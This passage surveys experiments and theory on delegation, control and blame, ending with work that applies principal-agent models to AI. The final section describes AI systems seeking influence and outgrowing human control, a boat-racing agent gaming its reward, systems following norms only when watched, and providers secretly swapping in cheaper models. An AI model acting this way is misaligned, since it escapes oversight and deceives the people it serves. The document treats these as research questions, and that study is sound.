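A low minimum reduced the average gift the most, because it forced little out of the selfish agents but still offended the generous ones. A minimum of 20 raised the selfish agents' gifts almost enough to make up for the offence. When Falk and Kosfeld asked the agents how they felt, most of those who had cut their gifts called the minimum a sign of distrust. Many principals seem to have expected this reaction. In an earlier draft, *Distrust* (2004), Falk and Kosfeld report that most principals set no minimum and received more on average than those who did.

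Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the full result. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and reported an unsuccessful replication. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, then ran the low and medium versions four times, with a total of 476 students. Control again led some agents to give less, but this loss was usually smaller than what principals gained by forcing selfish agents to give something. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

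Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues added a version in which everybody received a flat fee, so the points were worth no money. In that version, the hidden costs of control did outweigh the benefits. People may therefore express more resentment of control when doing so costs them no money, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask employees how they would react to a strict boss.

The replications support the finding that some people hold back effort when a principal restricts them, but weaken the conclusion that restrictions leave the principal worse off. A principal who imposes a minimum will often still do better than one who doesn't.

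### When control pays

Whether it does depends partly on arithmetic. Let s be the share of agents who are selfish and m the minimum. The others give more than the minimum in any case, but reduce their gifts by d if controlled. Control raises the average gift if

s × m > (1 − s) × d

If 30 percent of agents are selfish and the minimum is 10, control benefits the principal only if the generous agents cut back by less than about 4.3 points. If 60 percent are selfish, that limit rises to 15. Two groups of students who feel equally offended by control could therefore produce opposite results for the principal because one contains more selfish people. A higher minimum also helps the principal, as long as it doesn't offend people more.

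The formula also shows why an employer with loyal staff has more to lose from controlling them. In *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control* (Riener and Wiederhold, 2016), some pairs first played a coordination game, while others worked alone. Those with the shared experience always put in more effort afterwards, but control also reduced their effort more, particularly among agents who had coordinated successfully. A manager who builds team spirit and then introduces strict minimums may therefore lose some of the extra effort that team spirit produced.

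People also care how a limit comes about. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, one person chooses to impose a minimum on another and is not bound by it herself. In a later experiment where the minimum bound both parties, it no longer reduced effort.

The call centres also differ from the laboratory game in whether the agent breaks a rule. A caller who invents a pledge is lying and knows that the company may check. In the game, an agent who gives 15 points when he could have given 25 has broken no rule, since anything above the minimum is a gift. Monitoring therefore suits the call centres, as Aghion and Tirole's argument about inspection would suggest. It is riskier when the principal depends on effort she could not have demanded, such as a salesperson's patience with a difficult customer. This is a plausible way to reconcile the two sets of results, but no study described here varied both the type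 of control and the type of work.

The field evidence is probably also more reliable on the size of these effects, because Safelite's installers and the telemarketing staff were earning a living over months and could get used to a new rule or leave. The students in the laboratory met once, anonymously, and their "effort" was a transfer of points. Laboratory experiments, however, can show a motive directly. Some Safelite installers may have resented the piece rate and worked less willingly, but the average gain would have hidden this.

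These effects depend on different features of the agent, so not all of them apply to software. According to the agents in the experiment, the hidden cost of control arises because they feel distrusted. A bank that checks every decision made by its loan software doesn't risk this reaction from the software, although the loan officers who work alongside it may dislike the checks. Monitoring deterred some of the callers because they had a bonus and a job to lose. If detection alone doesn't change how a program behaves, catching its mistakes helps only once somebody corrects the program.

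A minimum could still do harm without hurting anyone's feelings, because it can be mistaken for the amount wanted. Someone told to make at least ten calls a day may conclude that ten is enough. Software could make the same mistake, which is a version of the ice cream cone problem. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment offers little support for this explanation in people, because their agents mostly spoke of distrust.

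Safelite's gains came partly from workers' decisions to stay or leave. Software doesn't make that choice, so the principal would have to select products herself by testing them and dropping the weaker ones.

### Why principals keep authority

Feelings also affect how principals behave. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a laboratory experiment with real money. In some versions, a principal who cared only about money should have given the agent the right to choose the project, so that the agent would investigate harder.

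Principals often kept the right to decide when delegating it would have been better. The outcome was worse than the model would predict from that mistake alone, because those who held the right tended to spend too much on investigating, and many people without it spent too little, even when more effort would have earned them money. A principal who kept authority therefore also lost some of the information the agent would otherwise have gathered.

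The experiment leaves several explanations open. A principal might keep authority because she dislikes risk or expects the agent to be lazy, without valuing authority in itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed the experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* to rule out these explanations. They first asked each principal for the minimum effort an agent would have to promise before she would delegate. At that level of effort, keeping the decision right and delegating it should be equally attractive to her, and each option amounts to a gamble with known prizes and odds. They later offered her the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked how much money each was worth to her.

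A principal who cared only about money would value the two gambles equally. Most people put a higher value on the gamble they would have got by delegating, by about 17 percent on average. A principal who values what she would get by deciding at $100 would therefore give up the right to decide only for something worth about $117, which means she values deciding for herself at about $17. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the difference, because the same person values both gambles. Doubts about the agent cannot explain it either, because the odds already take the agent's effort into account.

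A manager can also keep control because she overestimates how much it improves the work. Jeffrey Pfeffer tested this with 282 MBA students, who judged work to be better the more control they felt they had over it (Stanford GSB, 1997). A manager with this bias would think she was protecting quality. In Yukl and Fu's survey, only 24 percent of managers admitted that keeping interesting and enjoyable tasks for themselves was an important consideration, but some of the others may have had the same motive without recognising it.

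None of these studies measures how much the reluctance to delegate costs a real company, where a manager may also keep a decision because she will take the blame for it. Because the reluctance comes from the value the principal puts on deciding, it may persist when the agent is a computer program. She might even have less reason to overcome it, since she does not have to share authority with software to keep it cooperative. In Sloof and von Siemens's (2015) experiment, *Decision Initiation, Decision Implementation, and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, workers could sabotage a project if they were unhappy about who had the right to choose it. This possibility led to more delegation, but only when it was very costly for workers to obstruct informed decisions.

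## Experiments on delegation, regret and felt responsibility

The experiments on authority found that people will often give up money to keep a decision for themselves. Yet diners ask the waiter to pick a dish, and patients tell the doctor to do whatever she thinks best. Formal models explain such delegation mainly by what the agent knows. Psychologists and experimental economists have studied another motive: people who hand over a decision may not have to answer for it if it goes wrong.

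Experiments have used several measures to study whether people delegate to avoid responsibility. Some ask people to rate their felt responsibility, meaning how far they see an outcome as their own doing. Others let people pay to punish each other, which measures blame. The simplest count how many people delegate. These measures can give different results, since a manager can feel guilty about a decision that nobody blames her for, or delegate one only because she is busy.

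### Difficult choices

In a pilot study for *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams (2018) asked 196 people online to rank 14 ice cream flavours, then told them that only their fourth and fifth choices were left. Each person imagined disliking a flavour they had chosen, and also one that Jenny, the server, had chosen for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had chosen and 4.52 if Jenny had. They rated Jenny's at 1.69 if they had chosen and 3.27 if she had. People expected delegation to relieve them of some responsibility, but they still held themselves more responsible than Jenny.

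Steffel and Williams then ran eight experiments on when people delegate. Only two had real consequences. In one, 366 students received a free set of earphones and could either choose a set or ask the experimenter to give them the one he thought best. The choice was either easy (silver earbuds or black over-the-head headphones) or difficult (silver earbuds or grey earbuds). In the other, 200 volunteers tasted a jelly bean from a menu of either five or 25 flavours.

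The other decisions were hypothetical. Students imagined they had a neck injury and read about their treatment options in either plain language or medical jargon. Other people chose a new doctor, with or without a trade-off between convenient office hours and a short wait. They also chose between foreign films or, as before, between ice creams that they had ranked close together or far apart.

| Decision | Stakes | Delegated when easy | Delegated when difficult |
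|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones | Real | 11% | 28% |
| Jelly beans | Real | 17% | 28% |
| Neck surgery | Imagined | 20% | 38% |
| New doctor | Imagined | 29% | 44% |
| Foreign film | Imagined | 44% | 66% |
| Ice cream, with the option of having none | Imagined | 32% | 42% |

The effect is in the same direction in every experiment, although the jelly bean result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The earphone experiment is therefore the only one with real stakes that produced a firm result.

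The surgery experiment is the most interesting for agency theory, because the options were identical and only the wording changed. Students who read the jargon remembered less of it, but the gap in delegation remained among those who got all the details right (38 against 14 percent). An expert who explains a choice badly may therefore end up making it, and so gain real authority that the patient would have kept if the explanation had been clearer.

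### Regret, effort and expertise

In the experiment on choosing a doctor, the importance of the choice had no statistically significant effect on delegation. If people delegated difficult choices simply because deciding wasn't worth the trouble, they should have delegated less when more depended on the choice. Some of the 815 participants imagined that the choice would bind them for a year, with fees for switching early, while others could switch whenever they liked. Among those with a difficult choice, 41 percent delegated when it was binding and 48 percent when it wasn't. For easy choices, the figures were 29 and 28 percent.

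This is a weak test, though, because the two versions were supposed to differ in importance and hardly did. On a 7-point scale, people rated the importance of the binding choice at 4.93 and the other at 4.56. The result doesn't show that people would delegate the choice of a surgeon as readily as the choice of a film.

The film experiment tested whether people delegate to get better decisions. A friend who had seen either both of two films or neither offered to choose between them. People delegated to the informed friend 68 percent of the time and to the uninformed one 42 percent of the time, so expertise mattered at least as much as the difficulty of the choice. But even the uninformed friend was given 54 percent of the difficult choices, against 30 percent of the easy ones. The standard models can't easily explain why people would delegate to an agent who knows no more than they do. This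 may be partly because a friend knows their taste, since people in a separate test rated the uninformed friend's relevant expertise at 3.75 out of 7, well above the minimum.

Steffel and Williams think people delegate choices mainly to avoid regret. They distinguish regret from disappointment, which people feel when something turns out worse than they hoped, whoever chose it. People feel regret when they believe the bad outcome is their own fault. Delegating can make a bad outcome someone else's fault, even if it doesn't guarantee a better one. To test this explanation, Steffel and Williams asked 823 people how much they would like to delegate a choice of ice cream, and then how much regret and disappointment they would expect to feel if they chose badly themselves.

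People who expected more regret were more inclined to delegate. Expected disappointment predicted delegation only through its link with regret. But most of the effect of difficulty on delegation involved neither emotion. In the statistical model, the direct path from difficulty to delegation was estimated at between 0.18 and 0.41, while neither path through regret was estimated above 0.04. People answered the questions about their feelings after saying whether they would delegate, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. Regret probably plays a part, but the wish to avoid the work of choosing could account for much of the rest.

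People who dread a choice can also choose nothing. When Steffel and Williams added the option of having no ice cream, 9 percent of people took it when both flavours were unappealing and 1 percent when both were appealing. The difficulty of the choice made no difference. In their last experiment, 132 students imagined shopping for tea. With thirty teas on offer, 37 percent bought one if they had to choose alone, but 86 percent did if they could leave the choice to a shop employee. With six teas, being able to delegate made almost no difference (61 against 64 percent).

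The shop's gain is clearer than the customer's. None of the helpers in these scenarios had an obvious reason to choose badly, but a real shop employee may earn more on some teas than on others, and a customer who finds thirty teas bewildering would struggle to notice if the employee favored those.

### The wish to choose for oneself

Even when the choice was difficult, 72 percent of the students chose their earphones themselves. This fits a large body of research, much of it by Simona Botti and her colleagues, in which people want to decide for themselves.

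Botti and Sheena Iyengar found in 2004 that when the options were desirable, people were less satisfied if someone else chose for them. According to Steffel and Williams, people in this line of research also preferred to choose for themselves when the options were unpleasant, even though they would have been happier with the result if someone else had decided. In 2009 Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar extended this research to tragic medical decisions.

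Delegating a decision may also unexpectedly reduce people's self-control. Usta and Häubl (2010), in *Self-Regulatory Strength and Consumers' Relinquishment of Decision Control*, argue that people like to see themselves as free agents, so handing over a decision threatens their self-esteem, and coping with that threat uses up self-control. In their first study, 53 students held down a keyboard key for as long as they could. They then imagined booking a hotel in the Bahamas. Half chose between two hotels, and the other half learned that an experienced travel agent had chosen for them. Both groups heard that their hotel was the one previous guests preferred, so the results were equally good. Then they held down the key again.

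The students whose hotel the travel agent had chosen said they put less effort into the decision (3.17 against 5.86 on a scale from 0 to 10), but their endurance on the key fell more. In a second study, the difference disappeared when people had a chance to affirm their belief in free will, which supports the explanation based on self-esteem. In two more studies, people who recalled a decision they had delegated showed less self-control afterwards than people who recalled one they had made alone.

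These findings call for caution. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues tested in 23 laboratories whether self-control runs down with use, and found an effect close to zero. In the first study, the researchers assigned the students a travel agent, so the students never decided to delegate. The studies of memory avoid this problem, but the decisions that people remember delegating may have been more upsetting to begin with.

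Steffel and Williams use the same point to reconcile their results with Botti's. In most of the earlier experiments, the researchers determined who would choose, so participants whose choice was made by someone else had lost the freedom to choose. In the earphone experiment, participants could keep that freedom or give it up. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that an employer or a shop that imposes a surrogate on people should expect resentment even if many of them would have asked for one. But people who volunteer to delegate also differ from those who don't, so it is hard to compare chosen and imposed delegation fairly.

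### Choices made for other people

An employee who books a hotel for her boss risks being blamed if the boss dislikes it. Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham studied such choices in 2016, in seven experiments covering meals, hotels, investments and tasks. According to The Irish Times' *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs*, people were two to three times as likely to delegate when a choice affected others and the options were unappealing.

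Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes an experiment in which people imagined booking a room for a business trip, either for themselves or for their boss. They could leave the choice to an office manager, and did so more often when the room was for the boss, especially if the options were two-star rather than five-star hotels. But when people chose ice cream for themselves, about as many delegated the choice between two unappealing flavours (36 percent) as between two appealing ones (38 percent).

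Another version separated blame from felt responsibility. Some people imagined that the boss would know who had chosen the hotel, and others that he wouldn't. Those who imagined he would know delegated more, so fear of blame mattered. But even when he would never find out, the prospect of feeling responsible if his trip went badly made people delegate more than they did when choosing for themselves.

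People in these experiments also preferred delegates with the standing to take the blame. They avoided handing a choice to a colleague below them, because they expected to keep the responsibility and the blame if it went badly. They avoided delegating at all if they would remain officially responsible. The delegate's expertise didn't matter to them. They showed no similar wish to flip a coin or put the decision off.

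Mary Steffel suggests this helps explain why managers hold on to decisions they ought to give to their staff. If a manager expects to take the blame anyway, she loses control by delegating and gains no protection. Yukl and Fu's survey is consistent with this, since most of the managers thought visible mistakes were a reason to keep a task.

People may not welcome being handed a decision. Blunden (2019), in *The Downside of Delegation*, had people in a live chat either ask a partner for advice or hand the partner the decision. Of the partners who gave advice, 28 percent ended the relationship afterwards, compared with 43 percent of those who had to decide. Standard agency models assume that agents must be compensated for their effort, but leave out the discomfort of being responsible, which may also require compensation.

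### Selfishness through an agent

Economists have studied responsibility with real money, usually in a dictator game, where one player divides a sum between herself and a recipient who has no say. In three experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had principals play such a game repeatedly, either deciding how much to share or hiring agents to decide for them. When agents decided, recipients got significantly less, and in many cases close to nothing.

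A principal who wants a selfish division doesn't have to ask for one, because she can choose an agent who tends to make them. Bartling and Fischbacher, who ran a similar game, describe the explanation as diluted responsibility. The principal feels less responsible because she didn't make the division, and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

By the usual measure there was no problem here, because the agents served their principals well and agency loss was small. The harm fell on the recipients, who were not party to the contract and whom the theory normally leaves out.

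Delegation doesn't always make people less generous, however. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals chose whether to delegate. Those who kept the decision gave recipients less than agents gave when principals delegated. Some people may delegate to avoid looking selfish, but others who want the money evidently prefer to make the decision themselves to be sure of getting it.

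### Who takes the blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame directly by letting receivers punish in a dictator game, where they normally can't respond. In the main game, a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers share 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The fair division gives everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gives the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator can choose either division or let the delegate choose. Afterwards, one receiver may spend a point to take up to 7 points from the other players.

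The delegate earns as much as the dictator and has no extra information, so the usual reasons for delegating are absent. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version in which the dictator could delegate only to a die roll, which produced the unfair division 40 percent of the time.

| Who chose the unfair division | Points taken from dictator | Points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
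| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

When the delegate made the unfair choice, the dictator avoided more than two thirds of the punishment. Delegating to a die also shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to a person did. In the die version, dictators who chose unfairly themselves lost 4.64 points. Software resembles the die in some ways and a person in others, so the game doesn't show how much blame people would let a principal shift to a program.

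Dictators responded strongly to the threat of punishment. When receivers could punish, 56 percent of dictators delegated, compared with 17 percent when they couldn't. They were right to do so if they wanted money. Delegates chose unfairly 40 percent of the time, so a dictator who delegated could expect

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points

A dictator who decided for herself could expect about 4.8 points by being fair and 4.7 by being unfair. If receivers had taken the full 4.27 points from dictators whose delegates were unfair, a dictator who delegated could have expected only about 4.75 points, and delegation would have lost its advantage.

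When groups played for ten rounds, the pattern of punishment stayed the same, with receivers no less forgiving of dictators who delegated. The share of dictators who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five. Each main version had only about 35 dictators, but the difference between 17 and 56 percent is too large to attribute to chance.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula for responsibility. Let p₀ be the chance of an unfair division, in an observer's eyes, before anyone acts, and p₁ the chance once the dictator has delegated. If the delegate then chooses unfairly, the chance becomes 1. Each player is responsible for his or her share of the total increase, so the dictator's share is

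(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

or zero if delegating lowered the chance. In another version of the game, for instance, the dictator could only be fair or delegate. A separate group of students expected 62 percent of dictators to delegate and 39 percent of delegates to be unfair. That makes p₀ about 0.24 (0.62 × 0.39) and p₁ 0.39. The dictator raised the chance by 0.15 and the delegate by 0.61, which gives the dictator 20 percent of the responsibility.

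This formula explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 percent for a measure based only on how unequal the result was and 29 percent for one based on the player's intentions. But it underpredicts how much dictators were punished. In the version just described, dictators received about 35 percent of the punishment given to the two players. In the main game, the formula assigns them only 2 percent of the responsibility, but they received about 25 percent of the punishment. Receivers seem to have punished dictators for not guaranteeing a fair division when they could have.

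### Agents with no real choice

The delegate in Bartling and Fischbacher's game could have been fair, so it was reasonable to blame him. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested whether a principal can escape blame by using someone without that freedom. In his main game, the first player can divide $10 with a poorer player herself or sell the right to do so to an intermediary, who can't refuse and has to cover the price out of the $10. A fourth player watches and can reduce the first player's earnings.

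If the first player sells the right for $10, the intermediary has nothing left to share, so the poorer player gets nothing, just as if the first player had kept the $10. Yet the 64 participants took an average of $5.22 from a first player who kept the money and only $4.30 from one who sold the right. Selling therefore left her with $5.70 instead of $4.78.

The reduction is about 18 percent, much smaller than in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. One likely reason is that the intermediary had no choice at that price. Another is that the observer could punish only the first player.

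The effect also depends on how the act is described in the game. Coffman ran a smaller version with 24 people, in which the first player could take the money from the poorer player directly or have the intermediary take it. At $10, using the intermediary reduced punishment from $7.67 to $6.38. But in another variant that involved taking money, the intermediary made no significant difference.

*Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* reports a stronger result from experiments in which delegating ruled out a fair division. Dictators who delegated were still punished less than those who chose selfishly themselves, and the intermediary was punished more. Bartling and Fischbacher's formula can't account for this. An intermediary who can't change the result adds nothing to the chance of an unfair division, so all the responsibility should stay with the dictator. People apparently blame whoever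 is closest to the harm, even if that person could not have prevented it.

Credit seems to work similarly. In a separate study, Coffman found that people rewarded charitable giving less when he drew more attention to the charity between the donor and the people in need. A principal who wants praise therefore has a reason to do popular things herself and delegate unpopular ones. Bartling and Fischbacher quote Machiavelli giving princes this advice, and Epstein and O'Halloran described a similar pattern in Congress, which keeps control of tax breaks but delegates airline safety.

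Some businesses openly offer to take the blame for a client's unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher cite a consultancy that provides temporary executives to companies in trouble. The consultancy explained on its website that such an executive can make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent successor starts without the resentment. Companies may also hire temporary executives for their experience, and the laboratory games can't show how often they do it to avoid blame.

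### Feeling, blame and the decision to delegate

The evidence is strongest on blame and weakest on felt responsibility. This is partly because of what was at stake.

| Experiments | Main measure | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Steffel and Williams, pilot | Felt responsibility | Imagined |
| Steffel and Williams, earphones and jelly beans | Choice to delegate | Real goods |
| Steffel and Williams, other experiments | Choice or wish to delegate | Imagined |
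| Usta and Häubl, first study | Self-control after a decision | Imagined hotel, real physical task |
| Hamman and colleagues | Money left for recipients | Real money |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Choice to delegate and blame | Real money |
| Coffman, main game | Blame | Real money |

People who imagine disliking an ice cream may misjudge how they would feel if it really happened. The students who gave up the choice of earphones made a real decision, but Steffel and Williams didn't ask them how responsible they felt afterwards. The evidence linking people's feelings to their decisions to delegate therefore comes mostly from imagined cases.

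Bartling and Fischbacher's game, which was played for real money, offers a little evidence that felt responsibility can lead people to delegate even without fear of blame. When nobody could punish, 17 percent of dictators still delegated, although they would have earned more on average by choosing the unfair division themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that these players wanted the higher payoff without having to think of themselves as greedy, but there were only six of them.

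This distinction matters when designing rules for delegation, because rules can change who is blamed more easily than how people feel. If an organisation holds managers answerable for whatever their delegates decide, Steffel and her colleagues' results suggest that managers will delegate less, and the calculation for the dictator game shows why. But such a rule would also discourage managers from delegating to people who know more than they do. And it would not deter an employee who passes on a decision because she can't bear to make it, and who would do so even if nobody could ever find out who decided.

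## Theoretical work that applies the agency model to AI

The agency models described so far have people on both sides of the contract. Since 2019, economists and AI researchers have debated whether these models can be used to help judge the risks of delegating to very capable machines.

### The dispute over rents

The argument began with *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people could lose control of the future to AI systems. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, so a police force might use it to reduce reported crime when people want less actual crime. People could correct such measures for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to do so. Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence. Training wouldn't weed these systems out,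 because they would perform well in order to gain influence.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this was a fear about agents, and that he found no support for it in the large literature on them. He expects agency losses to grow roughly in proportion to activity. If a principal loses 10 of the 100 her agent could produce, then with an agent ten times as productive she would lose 100 and keep 900 instead of 90. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence isn't one of them. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the agents' rents are still modest.

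Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers. He doubted that the child would do worse by choosing more capable ones. He conceded that AI might be a special case, but said that those who think so should have to show why.

Christiano answered that the child is worse off once the neighbouring king has much cleverer advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to advisers whose reasoning he can't follow. Christiano also denied that his scenario needs unusually large rents. He explained to Carlier and Davidson (2020, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*) that ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and people would lose relative influence even as they grew richer.

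Suppose, for example, that people own 99 percent of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1 percent. Human wealth grows by 2 percent a year, and the AI systems' wealth grows by 10 percent because they save and reinvest their rents. After 61 years the AI systems own more than half of the wealth, although people are more than three times as rich as before. These growth rates are invented, and agency theory can't provide realistic ones because it covers how much an agent earns from a task but not what the agent does with the money. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who earns no unusual rent but spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots her employer.

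Hanson was not persuaded that this was Christiano's original point. He wrote that the fear of machines becoming wealthier than people is old, whereas the essay was clearly about agents who mislead the people they serve.

### What the existing models leave out

Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing agency models are little help in judging either Christiano's scenario or the older fear that a single AI system will cause a catastrophe by accident. One reason is that the models rarely feature an agent who is more capable than the principal. By their own account, they searched extensively and spoke with several contract theorists, but they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They don't describe how they searched, so there may be more. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could model such a principal but have rarely needed to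 for the questions they study.

The models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. In the earlier example of a job with a bonus of 10, an agent who worked gained 6 on average after subtracting his effort. Suppose he can also take an action that the principal has never thought of. It makes the job look successful every time, costs the agent 1 and does 1,000 worth of damage elsewhere. The agent takes it because he gains 9. His rent rises by only 3, so the principal can't infer the damage from the rent.

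Carlier and Davidson discuss a similar case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that anyone could easily write down a model of such a case. Economists have had little reason to study one because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions, and Garrett warned against taking their silence as proof that such cases can't happen.

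Small changes in assumptions can completely alter the results of agency models. Carlier and Davidson therefore doubt that results about salesmen and managers will carry over to machines with very different abilities.

Hanson replied that people could make this objection to any theory. Critics have written thousands of attacks on economics for drawing conclusions from unproven assumptions. He added that real principals often overlook what their agents might do. If models that ignore such oversights failed to explain many real cases, economists would have had good reason to write better ones.

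He is right that a theory can be useful even when its assumptions are false. Wells Fargo's managers did something the bank hadn't planned for, and the bank survived. But the losses in the models are modest partly because of the models' assumptions. A principal who knows every action and its consequences can refuse to delegate whenever she would lose by it, so she never expects to end up worse off than if she had kept the task. Such a model can't show that a less informed principal is safe, but it also gives no reason to expect a disaster, and Carlier and Davidson don't claim that it does. They think new models could still estimate how much rent AI agents would earn.

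### Objectives as contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on the economics of incomplete contracts, comparing a machine's objective to a contract that leaves things out. Designers often state the objective as a reward function, a rule that scores whatever the machine might do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around a group of targets collecting points without ever finishing the race.

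A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but people almost never write one. Someone who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't add that the deal is off if a hurricane destroys the crop. The parties can't foresee everything, writing more terms takes time, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Designers of AI systems similarly overlook circumstances, run out of time, or want things they don't know how to express as a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

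Some earlier results about pay can help with this. A self-driving car's designers can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but not for being considerate to other drivers. As in the multitask model, they may do better to weaken the reward for speed. Another old remedy is to sell the business to the agent, who then cares about everything that affects its value. The equivalent for a program that labels photographs on a social network would be to reward it for wider results, such as user numbers and good publicity, as well as for correct labels. This may be hard in practice, because a change in user numbers is very weak evidence of whether any one label was right.

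Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument is that law and custom fill the gaps in people's contracts. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one because she knows she might have to pay for breaking it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract. A robot that learned the job in an empty room, with a reward only for moving boxes, has no such term and knocks the vase over.

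Designers can't solve this by giving the robot a fixed list of norms. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, perhaps nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. The robot would need a way to find out which norms apply where it works.

A modern language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it starts out knowing far more about vases than that robot did. It is less clear whether it can pick up a local norm that its training didn't cover. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield (2026), had a language model join a group of other models that were discussing difficult exam questions. The group followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and refused to share its reasoning with a newcomer that didn't follow it.

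Newcomers that could only look back at earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rule. Those with an added component for working out norms did much better, but their success varied widely with the kind of rule. They also copied meaningless quirks of the group along with the real rule, even when penalised for it. The rules were pointless by design, so models may do better with norms that have an obvious purpose, though many workplace customs look just as arbitrary to a newcomer.

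*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that the usual training methods can't instil norms, because developers can only reward or penalise conduct that they notice. A system that always follows a rule therefore earns the same rewards as one that follows it only when someone would notice a breach. This is a good reason not to treat high training scores as proof that a system has adopted a norm. But it doesn't show that training must produce a system that breaks rules when it can do so unnoticed, since behaviour learned in training may carry over to cases that nobody checks. The paper allows one exception to its claim, for norms that someone enforces outside training and that the system can't rewrite, as courts and employers do for the worker with the boxes.

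### Paying for AI services

The theory of pay applies more directly to companies that sell AI services, because these companies want to make money. They often charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so they earn more from long-winded answers. They can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model than the customer expects.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that makes two hidden choices, which model to use and how many tokens to spend. If it spends x tokens, its accuracy is

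M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the best the model can do and k measures how quickly it gets there. More tokens always help, but each adds less than the one before. The customer sees only the accuracy and gives the provider a share of its value. When this share is small, the provider uses the cheaper model. Once the share passes a threshold, the better model earns it more and it switches.

They estimated M and k for several pairs of models. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller of two Meta Llama models reached at most 50 percent accuracy and the larger 82 percent. They set the larger model's price per token at four times the smaller one's. The table shows the results of their formulas for this pair, assuming each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer.

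| | Provider's share | Accuracy | Customer keeps | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer settles for the small model | 14% | 43% | 37.2 | 3.4 |
| Customer can insist on the large model | 23% | 63% | 49.0 | 4.6 |
| Customer wants the large model but can't see which one is in use | 37% | 70% | 44.6 | 14.0 |

If the customer can't check which model the provider uses, she has to offer 37 percent instead of 23 percent to make the provider choose the large one. This costs her 4.4 and triples the provider's profit to 14. The provider would have accepted the job for any profit above zero, so all of its profit is an agency rent.

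Sreenivas and Larson then used a learning program as the provider. It switched to the large model at a share of 41 percent, close to the predicted 37, and most other pairs of models gave similarly close results. Since they built the program to maximise profit, this shows that a provider could learn the best strategy by trial and error, but not that real companies follow it. For some pairs, the better model was so expensive to run that even a share of 100 percent would not have made the provider use it.

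Inspection can reduce the provider's rent. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) models a customer who can pay to inspect the work more closely. If the inspection is affordable and reveals which model the provider used, it removes the moral hazard entirely. Even a larger set of test questions reduces the rent, because it gives the customer a clearer signal. Inspection can also benefit the provider. In one experiment, it was worthwhile for the customer to pay for the most capable model only if she could inspect the work.

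Many customers have subscriptions that they can cancel at any time, so the number of tasks isn't fixed in advance. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) finds that the best contracts here depend on a running score of the evidence that the provider is using the promised model. Suppose the promised model answers correctly 90 percent of the time and a cheap substitute 60 percent of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the score by 1.5 (0.9/0.6) and each wrong one by 0.25 (0.1/0.4). With the promised model, the score grows by 37.5 percent per answer on average. With the substitute, it doesn't grow on average, no matter when the contract ends, so a cheating provider can't expect to profit from a lucky run.

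### AI agents that delegate to each other

An AI agent with a large task often passes parts of it to other AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that economists have already studied the difficulties this creates. They find three sources of information asymmetry. Each agent works from its own limited text, which the supervising agent may never see. The numbers that determine its behavior are too hard to interpret. And the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

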